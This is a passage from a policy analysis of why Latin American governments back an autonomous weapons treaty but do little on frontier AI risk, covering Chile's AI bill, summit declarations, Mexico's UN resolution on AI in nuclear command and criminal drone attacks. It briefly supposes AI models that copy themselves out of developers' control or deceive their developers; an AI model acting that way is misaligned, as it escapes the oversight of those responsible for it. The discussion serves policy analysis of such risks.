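Chile's bill follows the European Union's AI Act in sorting uses of AI into four levels: unacceptable, high, limited and no evident risk. The European law also has a tier that the Chilean bill lacks. Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara (2025), in *Ley de inteligencia artificial*, explain that this tier separates general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk from those that do not. The law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took at least 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or individual computer calculations.

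Laws that classify AI by use can miss frontier risk, which comes from what a model can do, whatever its supplier intends it for. Suppose a company sells a customer-service assistant that can also guide someone through making a toxin. The model would count as limited risk under a law that classifies uses, but a law with a tier for powerful models would apply to it whatever its advertised purpose. Classification by use also starts late, since a model could copy itself out of its developer's computers before anyone had put it to commercial use.

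Some provisions of the bill might still help. Under one of its principles, AI systems should withstand attempts by outsiders to use them illegally. Operators of high-risk systems would have to maintain human supervision and continuous risk management, and deactivate, withdraw or recover any system that broke the rules. Anyone could report a serious incident to the data protection agency. The 2024 message's definition of high risk includes significant harm to health and safety, and it left the list of high-risk systems to a later regulation, which a future government might have used against some dangerous models.

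The Chamber of Deputies has since shortened the bill. Amunátegui and colleagues count 18 permanent articles in the version that reached the Senate, and note that the deputies removed the technical council meant to advise the government on AI. According to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas* (2026), fines could reach 20,000 monthly tax units, roughly 1.5 million dollars. A fine that large would hurt a Chilean start-up far more than a frontier AI company.

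The three academics are among the bill's sharpest critics. They complain that it ignores how foundation models work, and they list the alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI systems pursue what people want, among the urgent matters that the European approach leaves unresolved. They would replace legal risk categories with technical standards for building models. But they also want to regulate AI sector by sector, and they endorse the view that applications are dangerous while models in themselves are not. That view would remove the reason for a frontier tier. It ​suits software with a known use, such as a hospital's diagnostic tool, but works badly for a model whose dangerous uses nobody has yet found.

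President José Antonio Kast's government, which took office in March 2026, wants a lighter AI law. In early July his science minister, Ximena Lincolao, attended a UN forum on AI governance in Geneva with representatives of more than 100 countries. T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026) reports that by the end of August she was calling Boric's bill incongruent and preparing to replace it entirely. The new version would draw on the United States and Singapore and encourage investment. *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley* (Corvalán, 2026) reports experts' warnings that it would be hard to cut bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected.

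The government then missed its own schedule for the replacement. In November, after waiting for it, the Senate's committee on science and the future unanimously approved the existing bill in principle. CNN Chile reports that the preliminary deadline for amendments was 4 December, and that the ministry was also supposed to present its proposal by then.

Chile has therefore moved away from preventive regulation in a year when AI models were improving quickly. The Kast government rejects the European approach, with its prohibitions and duties on particular uses, but Boric's bill had contained almost nothing on frontier risk for it to reject. The United States and Singapore, the two countries the government wants to learn from, both signed the Seoul ministers' statement.

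Colombia and Costa Rica also have bills before their legislatures. The *Informe de ponencia para primer debate al proyecto de ley número 442* presents a 2025 Colombian Senate bill that aims to guarantee the ethical development of AI. An October 2025 draft of the Costa Rican law lists human dignity and human rights first among its principles. It would apply to foreign companies that offer AI systems or models in Costa Rica, or whose activities have important effects there, though courts were meant to interpret that reach narrowly.

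### Six governments compared

The table lists these governments' records on frontier risk alongside their positions on an autonomous weapons treaty. The fourth column shows whether a government endorsed a summit text that mentions catastrophic or severe harm from frontier models.

| State | Autonomous weapons treaty | Summit texts signed | Text on catastrophic or severe harm | Domestic AI law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
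| Argentina | Co-sponsored draft Protocol VI; abstained on the 2025 resolution | None | None | No general law by the end of 2025 |
| Brazil | Supports; proposed negotiations in 2026 | Bletchley, Paris, New Delhi | Bletchley | Senate text has duties on systemic risk; Chamber has delayed its vote |
| Chile | Supports; signed Brazil's 2025 statement | Bletchley, Seoul, Paris, New Delhi | Bletchley and Seoul | Bill classifies uses; government wants a lighter one |
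| Colombia | Supports; signed Brazil's 2025 statement | New Delhi | None | Bill in the Senate |
| Costa Rica | Supports; hosted the Belén conference | New Delhi | None | Draft would cover some foreign developers |
| Mexico | Supports; proposed negotiations in 2026 | Seoul, Paris, New Delhi | Seoul | No general law by the end of 2025 |

Chile contradicts the premise most clearly. It supports the treaty and signed every summit text, including the two that describe frontier risk in the strongest terms. Brazil and Mexico contradict it in part. Argentina contradicts it for a different reason. It can no longer count as a firm supporter of the treaty, so its positions on the two subjects do not contrast.

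Colombia, Costa Rica and most of the smaller states fit the premise better. Uruguay signed only the Paris statement. Bolivia, Cuba, Guatemala, Paraguay and Peru signed only the New Delhi one. The Dominican Republic, Ecuador, El Salvador, Honduras, Nicaragua, Panama and Venezuela signed none of the four statements. In most of these cases, the summit lists show only that the country did not sign.

Chile, Brazil and Mexico have spent years asking for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, but on frontier risk even they have signed only non-binding texts that other governments initiated. They accept that the danger exists but have not campaigned about it, so their reticence is better described as low priority than as scepticism.

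### Whether the pattern is Latin American

The summit lists also show how Latin America compares with other developing regions. The figures below count only states listed by name and leave out regional organisations such as the African Union, whose commission signed the Paris statement.

| Region | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul ministers 2024 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America (19 states) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
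| Africa (54 states) | 3 | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| South-East Asia (11 states) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

At every summit, a larger share of Latin American states attended than of African states. South-East Asia's share was higher at first, partly because of Singapore, a rich country with an AI industry, but Latin America's was higher by New Delhi. By this measure Latin American governments are no more reticent than those of other developing regions, though the measure is crude because the host decides whom to invite.

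In all three regions, the same few governments account for most of the early signatures. Chile, Kenya, Rwanda and Indonesia signed all four texts, while most of their neighbours signed none before Paris. The hosts seem to have wanted two or three governments from each region, and they chose mostly large countries or ones with an active digital policy, so Ecuador's absence from Bletchley doesn't show that it cared less about frontier risk than Kenya did.

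Some countries outside Latin America also combine strong support for a weapons treaty with little activity on frontier risk. The West African bloc ECOWAS wants binding rules on autonomous weapons, but Nigeria is its only member that signed at Bletchley or Seoul. Sierra Leone co-sponsored the draft Protocol VI but, like Ecuador and Panama, is on none of the four summit lists. The Philippines is more like Mexico, since it has campaigned for a weapons treaty and also signed the Seoul ministers' statement.

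## AI in nuclear command as a test case

Latin American governments have mostly signed texts on frontier AI risk that others wrote. In 2025, however, Mexico wrote a text on AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons and took it to the General Assembly's First Committee. The subject is military, like autonomous weapons, but a mistake could kill millions of people, a scale comparable to the worst outcomes feared from frontier models. If the region's governments were indifferent to AI catastrophes in general, they would be expected to ignore the text.

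### How AI could lead to a mistaken launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network of sensors, computers, radio links and officers that a state uses to detect an attack, decide how to respond and send orders to its forces. In a 2026 analysis for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani use "AI" in this setting to mean systems trained on large datasets, which excludes older software that follows rules written in advance.

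AI could sort satellite and radar signals for early warning faster than an officer can. But no country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles, so developers have to train such a system on tests and simulations, and it may fail in a real crisis. Even a system that wrongly reported an attack only once in a million checks would, if it checked every minute, raise a false alarm about every two years. Because real attacks are far rarer than that, nearly every alarm would be false.

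In September 1983 a Soviet warning system, which did not use modern AI, reported five American missiles after sunlight reflected off clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report a false alarm, partly because he doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with so few missiles. Software that only classifies sensor readings does not assess whether an attack makes strategic sense.

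AI could also advise leaders by combining reports, estimating an enemy's intentions and ranking possible responses. Mennesson and Harjani warn that officials under pressure may rely too much on such advice, as with software that recommends targets, and that its speed may leave less time for deliberation and diplomacy. Arms Control Today's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* adds that AI spread across the network could give leaders false confidence in their information. For example, one program might misread a military exercise as preparation for an attack, and a second program might use that reading in its own assessment. A president could then mistake the two reports for independent confirmation and deliberately order a launch based on false information.

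The most direct danger is software that can order or carry out a launch by itself. A false alarm could then start a war before anyone could question it, and an intruder who took over the software might cause a launch that no government wanted. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement does not cover the risk that a human might follow bad advice from software.

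AI might also make nuclear command safer. The European Leadership Network's *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025) argues that many of the risks and benefits come from the same technical features. For example, a president who gets a clear picture sooner could use the extra minutes to think or could decide faster.

### Mexico's resolution

Mexico began consulting other governments in July 2025 and introduced its draft on 30 October. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), Mexico's delegate warned that failing to deal with the subject would increase the risks and could lead to "a catastrophic scenario".

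Mexico submitted the draft with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. Ten more states co-sponsored it: Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Equatorial Guinea, Honduras, Indonesia and Ireland. Nine of the sixteen sponsors were Latin American.

The UN General Assembly's adopted text, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), gives two main reasons for concern. AI in nuclear command could reduce human control, distort the information leaders receive and shorten the time they have to act. AI systems also have technical flaws, including malfunctions, biases and vulnerability to intrusion. These flaws could produce "hallucinations" (plausible but false outputs) and lead to "serious and catastrophic outcomes" such as an accidental nuclear strike.

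The Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems until states eliminate nuclear weapons. It urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that AI will not initiate a decision to use the weapons on its own. It also wanted governments to develop common understandings and confidence-building measures.

These requests go further than the agreement between Biden and Xi, because they cover warning and communications as well as the final decision. But the text does not define human control or oversight, and it gives nobody the power to check compliance. Mexico assured delegates that the text would cost nothing and create no new mechanism. Egypt voted for it but regretted that Mexico had given up much of the text's original ambition in an attempt to win over the nuclear-armed states, which "still elected to turn their back", according to the United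 Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

The First Committee adopted the draft resolution on 31 October by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. In *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, Klare (2025) calls the resolution the Assembly's first attempt to address AI in nuclear command.

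### The objections of the nuclear-armed states

None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the resolution. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it in the First Committee, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

Russia called the draft premature because governments had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant. It also wanted nuclear-armed states to lead any discussion, as part of wider talks on strategic stability. Russia had a point about definitions, and Mennesson and Harjani also list the meaning of human control among the unanswered questions. But China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already publicly committed to human control without an agreed definition.

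France, the United Kingdom and the United States said in a joint explanation that the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, RSIS reports. That is accurate, since it mentions benefits only for disarmament, such as better verification. But Australia also wanted more on the benefits and still voted yes. Mennesson and Harjani suggest that the nuclear powers wanted to avoid even the expectations that a non-binding resolution can create. This seems likely, because the text calls on them to publish policies on some of their most secret systems.

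India said that people would make any decision to use its nuclear weapons. But it also said that AI might improve nuclear command and that governments should not stigmatise a whole technology. Pakistan, by contrast, complained that the draft overlooked dangers from AI outside command systems. It also said the sponsors had ignored differences in how nuclear-armed states manage their systems and what they disclose.

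The Assembly put the subject on the provisional agenda for its session that began in September 2026, so governments could return to it but did not have to propose a second resolution. The subject had already come up that June, when the UN held three days of informal talks in Geneva on military AI in general. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the talks as the first such gathering under UN auspices. Most of the discussion concerned conventional warfare, but some participants warned that AI in nuclear command could escalate a conflict, and many insisted that humans must make nuclear decisions.

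Those talks resulted from a separate 2025 resolution on military AI. The United States also voted against it, calling it a step towards "a global governance regime" for a critical technology.

### The Latin American votes

Sixteen of the nineteen Latin American states voted for Mexico's draft in the First Committee, according to the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). Argentina voted against it, and Nicaragua and Venezuela do not appear in the roll call. Venezuela had probably lost its vote over unpaid dues, but Nicaragua voted on other nuclear drafts that day and may have chosen not to vote on this one.

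The committee also voted separately on two paragraphs. The table compares those votes with the vote on a broader nuclear disarmament resolution, which Brazil and Mexico helped write.

| Vote on 31 October 2025 | For, against, abstaining | Latin American votes |
|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command, whole text | 115–8–44 | 16 for; Argentina against |
| Paragraph on AI's technical flaws | 94–8–47 | 16 for; Argentina against |
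| Paragraph putting the subject on the 2026 agenda | 101–7–43 | 16 for; Argentina against |
| Nuclear disarmament commitments, whole text | 127–39–12 | 17 for; Argentina abstained |

Argentina and Burundi were the only states without nuclear weapons to vote against the draft as a whole in the committee. Germany, Japan and South Korea, which depend on American nuclear protection, abstained. Argentina also took a harder line on this draft than on autonomous weapons, where it abstained a week later.

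Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) does not list Argentina among the governments that explained their votes on Mexico's draft. Argentina supported a text on helping the victims of nuclear weapons the same day, so a general dislike of nuclear resolutions cannot fully explain its vote. The draft's subject and Argentina's alliance with Washington may both have played a part, as they may have in its abstention on autonomous weapons.

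Argentina's vote against the resolution is the closest any Latin American government has come to formally rejecting a warning about an AI catastrophe. But Argentina may have believed the danger was real and still opposed the resolution, as the United Kingdom presumably did.

Paraguay supported Mexico's text as a whole and the paragraph on catastrophic outcomes less than four months before it voted against the UN's scientific panel on AI. Its objection to the panel therefore probably did not come from a belief that AI is harmless.

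### Concern about AI or about nuclear weapons

Of the sixteen Latin American states that voted for the resolution, only Brazil, Chile and Mexico had endorsed a summit text that mentions catastrophic or severe harm from frontier models. The other thirteen include Colombia and Costa Rica, which sponsored the resolution, and El Salvador, which helped Mexico submit it. Their lack of endorsement is therefore poor evidence that they were indifferent to every kind of AI catastrophe.

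But these governments may have cared about nuclear weapons and not much about AI. Latin America banned nuclear weapons from its territory in the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, and most of its governments support the 2017 treaty that bans them everywhere. All sixteen also voted for the broader disarmament resolution on the same day. The phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" accompanies each of the three requests in Mexico's text, so diplomats could have voted for it out of habit, without considering AI.

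The worldwide vote also followed nuclear alliances more closely than opinions about AI. In December the Assembly adopted the general resolution on military AI with 167 votes in favour, while Mexico's text received 118. NATO members accounted for 29 of the 44 abstentions on Mexico's draft in the First Committee.

The separate vote on the paragraph about AI's technical flaws is better evidence of what governments thought about AI, because a government could support human control of nuclear weapons without accepting the warning about AI. Switzerland, for example, supported the resolution but abstained on that paragraph because it thought the wording might exaggerate the risk that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. All sixteen Latin American countries that supported the resolution also accepted the paragraph. The nine sponsors among them could hardly have abstained on their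 own text, but Cuba, Ecuador, Guatemala, Panama, Paraguay, Peru and Uruguay were free to do so.

Mexico's effort also suggests that it thought AI added to the nuclear danger. It spent months negotiating this resolution even though it already had other nuclear resolutions to promote, including one on the treaty banning nuclear tests. But disarmament diplomats have a reason to look for new arguments against nuclear weapons, and AI was a popular subject. Reaching Critical Will reported that October that more delegations than ever were worried about AI in nuclear command.

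The votes and Mexico's initiative make it unlikely that these governments were indifferent to AI catastrophes in general. They are much weaker evidence of concern about frontier models, because a specialised program that misreads radar signals could contribute to a mistaken launch without any frontier model. The word "hallucinations" suggests that the drafters were also thinking of language models, but they asked nothing of the companies that build them.

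AI in nuclear command adds a new way for existing weapons to go off by mistake. A model that helps a terrorist make a pathogen, or that escapes its developers' control, would create a danger that no existing weapons treaty in the region was written to prevent. A Latin American proposal to the General Assembly on either danger would be much stronger evidence of concern about frontier risk than the vote on nuclear command.

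## Explanations from harm, existing law and the cost of a ban

Mexico's nuclear resolution dealt with weapons that already exist and made demands only of governments. Mexico, which has no nuclear weapons, gave up nothing by proposing it. For most of Latin America, autonomous weapons are similar in all three respects. Frontier models differ because the catastrophe people fear from them is still a forecast, private companies build them, and limits on them might deprive the region of something it wants.

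Each of these differences could explain why Latin American governments have done more about autonomous weapons than about frontier AI. Officials often say why they want a weapons treaty but seldom why they have not proposed anything on frontier models, so the explanations for the latter are mostly analysts' inferences.

### Nearness of harm

Governments tend to act sooner on dangers their citizens already face. Criminals and guerrillas in Latin America kill people with drones, and better software could make some of those drones autonomous. If this danger explains why the region wants a treaty, we would expect officials to mention armed groups when they argue for one. We would also expect the countries with the most drone attacks to be among the treaty's main supporters, and their support to grow as attacks increase.

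Campaigners made this argument before the Belén conference. In 2020 Muñoz and Díaz warned in *Los riesgos de las armas autónomas*, a pamphlet for the Latin American disarmament network SEHLAC, that governments might buy or copy autonomous weapons for policing, and that border forces might use them against migrants. They also expected smugglers to bring the weapons from the United States, as they already bring guns. Mexico's foreign minister had said in 2019 that 2.2 per cent of the arms sold in the United States ended up in Mexico.

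Some officials have since given similar reasons. Costa Rica told the Secretary-General in 2024 that drug traffickers could use autonomous weapons, and CARICOM's declaration mentions criminals and terrorists. The 2025 draft UN resolution expresses concern about proliferation to "unauthorized recipients and non-State actors", but last in a list that begins with an arms race. The Belén Communiqué instead cited the dehumanisation of war and the need for accountability.

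### Drone attacks in Mexico, Colombia and Brazil

The Mexican defence ministry counted 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023, according to *Illicit Innovation* by CSIS, a Washington policy institute. NCITE, an American counterterrorism research centre, counted far fewer, with 221 incidents and 77 deaths from 2021 to 2025, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The two presumably define an attack differently. The harm also includes displacement. Brookings' *How Mexican cartels are using drones, now and in the future* describes how the Jalisco New Generation Cartel bombed rural areas of Michoacán and drove out tens of thousands of people.

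Colombia now has the most widespread drone attacks. Its defence ministry counted 61 successful attacks against the security forces in 2024 and 333 in 2025, according to the UN Mine Action Service's *Uncrewed aircraft systems with explosive payloads* (2026). ACLED, which records political violence worldwide, counted 38 and 149 for the same years. The Ideas for Peace Foundation, a think tank, counted 323 attacks between January and September 2026, 95 per cent more than in the same months of 2025, according to ABC News' *Colombia races to counter a surge in drone bomb attacks* (2026). The totals differ a good deal, but all are rising fast. Since 2024 the attacks have killed 28 soldiers and six civilians and wounded 424 soldiers, according to official figures in Semana's *Así ensamblan con pentolita y fibra óptica los drones Kamikaze* (2026).

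In Brazil, gangs first used drones to smuggle phones, drugs and weapons into prisons, and have since begun using them to drop explosives. During a police raid on the Comando Vermelho gang in Rio de Janeiro in October 2025, a bomb fell on the security forces from the air, according to Amaya's CNN report, *Drones are becoming organized crime's weapon of choice in Latin America*.

No autonomous weapon has been documented in any of these attacks. UNMAS describes the drones in Colombia as mainly remote-controlled, with an operator who flies one over the target and clicks to release the bomb. The armed groups there mostly adapt commercial models, which can carry up to five kilograms and fly for 22 minutes to an hour.

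A pilot usually steers a "kamikaze" drone into its target using the drone's camera, although the name suggests a machine that attacks by itself. Experts told Amaya that organised crime in the region had not used such drones, but *The Future of Criminal Drone Use in Latin America* (Ziemer, 2025) documents them in Mexico from April 2025 and in Colombia from that June. On either account, a person still chose the target.

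Semana also reports alarm about armed groups adding artificial intelligence to drones. The additions may be minor, since AI can steady a drone in flight or keep it locked on to a target its pilot has picked without making the drone autonomous.

Countermeasures could push armed groups towards autonomous drones. An army can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Armed groups can prevent this by connecting the two with a thin fibre-optic cable, but the cable limits how freely the drone can move. They could also use a drone that finds its own target and so needs no link. Ziemer adds that attacks on drone pilots would increase the demand for drones that need no pilot.

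In September 2025, Ziemer judged that pilotless systems were beyond Latin American groups for the time being. That judgement may already be out of date. He also thought fibre-optic drones were unlikely to become a significant force in the region, but by June 2026 the commander of Colombia's armed forces was describing attacks with wire-guided drones (Latin America Reports, *Colombia’s top military commander says army facing increasingly sophisticated drones*, 2026). In a Colombian military intelligence journal, Prieto-Méndez and Pirateque-Perdomo (2026) forecast that piloted kamikaze drones would appear by 2030, although Ziemer had already documented them.

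Governments are acquiring similar technology. In October 2025, Colombia's army presented a drone battalion whose aircraft can recognise faces and track vehicles, according to the OECD's *Colombian Army Deploys AI-Enabled Drone Battalion Amid Armed Conflict* (2025). Software that recognises a face for a human operator could also serve as an autonomous weapon's targeting system. The Dragom, an attack drone built in Colombia, has an autonomous mode, though this may only mean that it can fly a route by itself.

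Haiti, which is not one of the nineteen states, is an example of the harm that police use of armed drones can cause. Human Rights Watch, cited by Amaya, found that security forces' drone strikes killed at least 1,243 people, including 17 children, between March 2025 and January 2026. Nothing suggests that those drones chose their own targets.

### How well nearness fits

UNMAS names six Latin American countries where criminal groups have used drones with explosives: Brazil, Colombia, Ecuador, Mexico, Peru and Venezuela. The table compares how many of the six sponsored the main texts on autonomous weapons with how many of the other thirteen did. The figures for 2025 come from the UN General Assembly record.

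| Text | Sponsors among the six | Sponsors among the other thirteen |
|---|---|---|
| Draft Protocol VI, 2022 | 1 | 6 |
| First Committee resolution, 2023 | 2 | 4 |
| First Committee resolution, 2024 | 3 | 5 |
| First Committee resolution, 2025 | 5 | 5 |

Sponsorship among the affected countries grew along with the attacks, as one would expect if nearness to them mattered. But the numbers are small, and there are other possible reasons. Brazil, for example, may have wanted to stay neutral while it chaired the expert group in 2022 and 2023. The 2022 figures count against the explanation, because countries without armed criminal drones wrote most of the region's first draft treaty. At least twelve of the region's governments already wanted a ban in 2019, before Mexico had more than a handful of attacks and five years before the first lethal one in Colombia.

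A more basic difficulty is that the treaty would not ban the drones now killing Colombian soldiers, because people pilot them. Using them to murder police officers is already a crime. The harm a treaty would prevent is still a forecast, though it requires fewer new steps than an escaped AI model does. CSIS notes that ordinary firearms kill far more people in Mexico and Colombia than drones do, so a government that ranked dangers by present harm would address guns before drones.

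Some risks from frontier AI are not remote either. In 2022 Costa Rica declared a national emergency after ransomware gangs disabled systems at its finance ministry and other public bodies. The attackers did not need frontier AI, but it could make such attacks cheaper and more frequent. Less than a year later, Costa Rica hosted a conference on autonomous weapons, although no gang had used such weapons against the country.

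Nearness to harm therefore explains the growing support of countries like Colombia better than it explains where the campaign began. It may matter mainly because it makes autonomous weapons easier to imagine. Someone who has heard a drone overhead can picture one without a pilot, but most people have experienced nothing like an AI model that deceives its developers.

### The legal footing

A treaty on autonomous weapons can build on law that governments already accept. Humanitarian law gives attackers duties and makes states responsible for their armed forces, and courts can convict individuals of war crimes. Drafters can copy the form of the existing CCW protocols. Diplomats can present a new rule as a more precise version of an old one. For example, they can present a limit on where and for how long a machine may search for targets as a more precise version of the duty to distinguish civilians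 from combatants.

No comparable body of international law covers frontier risk. Nothing in the law of war determines when a model is too dangerous to release, or who has to stop a developer from releasing it. Most developers are private companies in the United States and China. A Latin American country's law could apply to them when they sell a model there, which may be too late.

If a basis in existing law matters to officials, they can be expected to defend the weapons treaty on legal grounds and to be more willing to address other AI dangers when the duties would fall on governments rather than companies.

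Their statements fit the first of these expectations well. Brazil (2025) wants a binding instrument because of autonomous weapons' "potentially profound consequences" for humanitarian law. It praises the expert group's draft for keeping people responsible and accountable for the use of force, and treats human control as a way to comply with the law. In a 2025 statement, Mexico condemned states for leaving treaties that ban whole classes of weapons, calling the withdrawals a dangerous precedent for international law. It then supported the expert group's text as a solid basis for further work.

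Officials give these reasons themselves, so they deserve more weight than motives that analysts attribute to officials. But diplomats at a meeting on humanitarian law will naturally argue in terms of that law, whatever their motives. A government that wanted a treaty because it feared drug cartels would probably cite the same duties.

The nuclear resolution is better evidence, because its sponsors could have addressed AI companies as well as governments but did not. Brazil's Senate went further in domestic legislation by approving duties for developers of general-purpose models, so legislators can find a legal basis for regulating companies if they want to.

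A lack of legal precedent cannot explain why Chile's bill has no tier for powerful models, because its drafters could have copied the European Union's.

International law is also more useful against frontier risk than the explanation implies. The Biological Weapons Convention requires its parties to stop anyone on their territory from developing biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its parties to declare certain private chemical plants and admit inspectors. A Latin American government could propose that states test AI models for the ability to help someone make a pathogen, as a way of carrying out the Biological Weapons Convention. As in a weapons treaty, the duty would fall on governments, which would impose the tests on companies.

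The AI companies' location outside the region also does little to explain the difference, because the leading makers of autonomous weapons are outside it too. Costa Rica and Panama have no armies, so a treaty that bound only countries like them would change nothing on a battlefield. Both have still campaigned for a treaty in the hope of influencing countries that do have such weapons. They could try to influence the countries that host AI companies in the same way.

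The legal explanation is more convincing for loss of control than for misuse. A criminal who uses a model to make a toxin breaks laws that every country has. If a model copies itself to other computers against its developer's wishes, there may be no criminal, attacker or armed conflict, and a lawyer would have almost no existing law to work from. But if the explanation covers only loss of control, it doesn't account for the region's lack of proposals on AI and biological weapons.

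### The cost of a ban

A government loses little by banning a weapon it neither has nor plans to build, and it gains if the ban restrains others. It could lose more by limiting frontier models. Developers might delay or withhold new models from small markets, investors might go elsewhere, and local companies might lose the chance to build large models later. On this view, countries with arms industries should be wary of a weapons treaty, and those hoping to build AI industries should be wary of limits on models.

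Brazil is the region's best test of the first half of this explanation. Embraer, its largest aerospace company, exports the Super Tucano light attack aircraft and the C-390 military transport. According to the Miami Herald's *Report warns Latin America’s criminals are turning drones into tools of war*, Brazil has the region's largest state drone fleet and a growing drone industry. Its army has also tested a Brazilian radar designed to detect small drones, according to CSIS.

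Brazil has nevertheless done as much for the treaty as almost any government, including drafting the joint statement of 2025 and proposing negotiations in October 2026. Having an arms industry evidently does not prevent a country from supporting a treaty. But Brazil supports the two-tier approach, which would let its companies keep making drones and defence systems as long as people controlled them. It also wants to negotiate within the CCW, where it could block anything that threatened its industry. The treaty may therefore do little harm to Brazil's arms industry, though this is an inference, since Brazil does not discuss the industry in its own paper.

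Argentina is more open about what it could lose from regulation. In a 2025 submission on military AI, it warned against "general or premature regulations" that could restrict its development of legitimate defensive technologies. It also asked for help in closing the technological gap between states. In the same list of principles, it called meaningful human control essential, so it objected more to the breadth and timing of the rules than to their aim.

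Argentina once had a formidable arms industry. The state manufacturer Fabricaciones Militares at one time made up 15 per cent of the national economy, according to a policy brief from Swansea University, and Argentine engineers built an early radio-guided military drone with a chainsaw engine. But industry cannot explain why the country retreated when it did. Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report* (2024) still listed Argentina as a supporter of a binding treaty, and over the following year its foreign policy changed far more than its factories did.

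Colombia may soon be a harder test than Brazil. It signed the joint statement and sponsored the 2025 resolution while its army was acquiring drones with AI. President Abelardo de la Espriella, who took office in August 2026, wants a counter-drone system with offensive capabilities, according to ABC News. A system that shoots down drones on its own would probably be lawful under the two-tier approach, because it attacks objects. A system that targeted the drones' pilots would be much harder to justify, but an army under daily attack might eventually want one.

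### What limits on models would cost

Latin America spends little on AI for the size of its economy. Rovira (2026) puts AI spending in Latin America and the Caribbean at $11.3 billion in 2025, compared with $251.7 billion in North America. The region accounts for 2.6 per cent of world AI spending and 6.3 per cent of world output. Rovira also gives 2.6 per cent as the region's share of AI investment.

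The region's share of AI computing is probably even smaller than its share of AI spending, which includes software and services. A Chilean company that rents a model running in Virginia adds to Latin American spending but not to the region's computing capacity. That capacity varies widely between countries, according to ILIA, a regional index of AI development.

Latin Americans use AI far more than they produce it. The region accounts for 14 per cent of the world's visits to AI tools and 11 per cent of its internet users, according to ECLAC, the UN's economic commission for the region. It supplies only 1.6 per cent of world exports of information and communications services, by Rovira's figures.

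These numbers can support arguments both for and against limits on frontier models. Latin America depends on foreign models, so it has reason to fear rules that would make them more expensive, delay them or make them unavailable. But it also has almost no frontier developers of its own to protect. If governments slowed the largest companies, the cost would fall mainly on American and Chinese investors, and Latin American developers would have more time to catch up. By that reasoning, the region should be among the strongest supporters of limits.

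The effects of a limit on AI depend largely on the kind of limit. A requirement to test models for dangerous abilities would delay users' access by weeks or months. A cap on the computing power used in training would deny them more capable models altogether. Requiring licences for every AI product, whatever its size, would most burden local start-ups that cannot afford lawyers.

Officials have mostly talked about cost in connection with domestic laws. Chile's government wants a lighter AI law partly to encourage investment, and the draft Protocol VI protects the peaceful use of AI, so concern about access predates the present governments. The same countries have still sought limits on military uses. Mexico's *Contribución de México al informe del Secretario General*, a 2025 submission, accepts that military AI may offer benefits but calls for urgent attention to its dangers.

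Cost also doesn't explain why some governments are more reticent than others. Brazil and Chile are among the region's leaders in AI, so they should have the most to lose from limits on models, yet both endorsed the Bletchley warning of catastrophic harm. A law is a better test than a declaration, which commits a government to little. The European tier that Chile left out of its 2024 bill starts at a level of computing that probably no Latin American developer has reached, so it would have cost Chilean start-ups almost nothing. The bill did include rules on everyday uses of AI, which would have applied to many of those start-ups.

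## Explanations from history, forum and advocacy

Cost does not explain why Chile's bill lacks a tier for powerful models, so perhaps nobody with influence in Santiago was asking for one. Governments often take up a problem because they have dealt with a similar one before, have a say in the forum that discusses it, or keep hearing about it from outsiders. All three reasons applied to Latin American foreign ministries when they took up autonomous weapons, but they applied much less to frontier AI.

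### A region used to banning weapons

In February 1967 Latin American governments opened the Treaty of Tlatelolco for signature in Mexico City. It bans nuclear weapons throughout the region. The idea had gained support after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. All 33 states of Latin America and the Caribbean now belong to the treaty. In a separate protocol, the five recognised nuclear powers promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members. Alfonso García Robles, the Mexican diplomat who led the negotiations, shared the 1982 Nobel Peace Prize.

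The Treaty of Tlatelolco gave the region's diplomats a method in which countries without a weapon write the rule themselves, then ask the countries that have it to promise to respect the rule. The "zone of peace" that the region's leaders proclaimed in Havana in 2014 belongs to the same tradition, though it is only a political declaration.

If this history explains the campaign on autonomous weapons, the governments that worked hardest on earlier bans should also be leading this one in much the same way. They should respond faster when AI affects a weapon than when it does not.

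Mexico fits the historical explanation best. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) lists it in the core groups of states behind the 1997 landmine ban, the 2008 cluster munitions ban and the 2017 nuclear ban. Peru was in the core group for the cluster munitions ban, and Brazil was in the one for the nuclear ban. Elayne Whyte Gómez, a Costa Rican ambassador, chaired the negotiations on the nuclear ban. Human Rights Watch co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign and wrote the report to persuade governments to move treaty talks out of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its assessment of the CCW is therefore that of an advocate, though its account of who led the earlier treaties is not in dispute.

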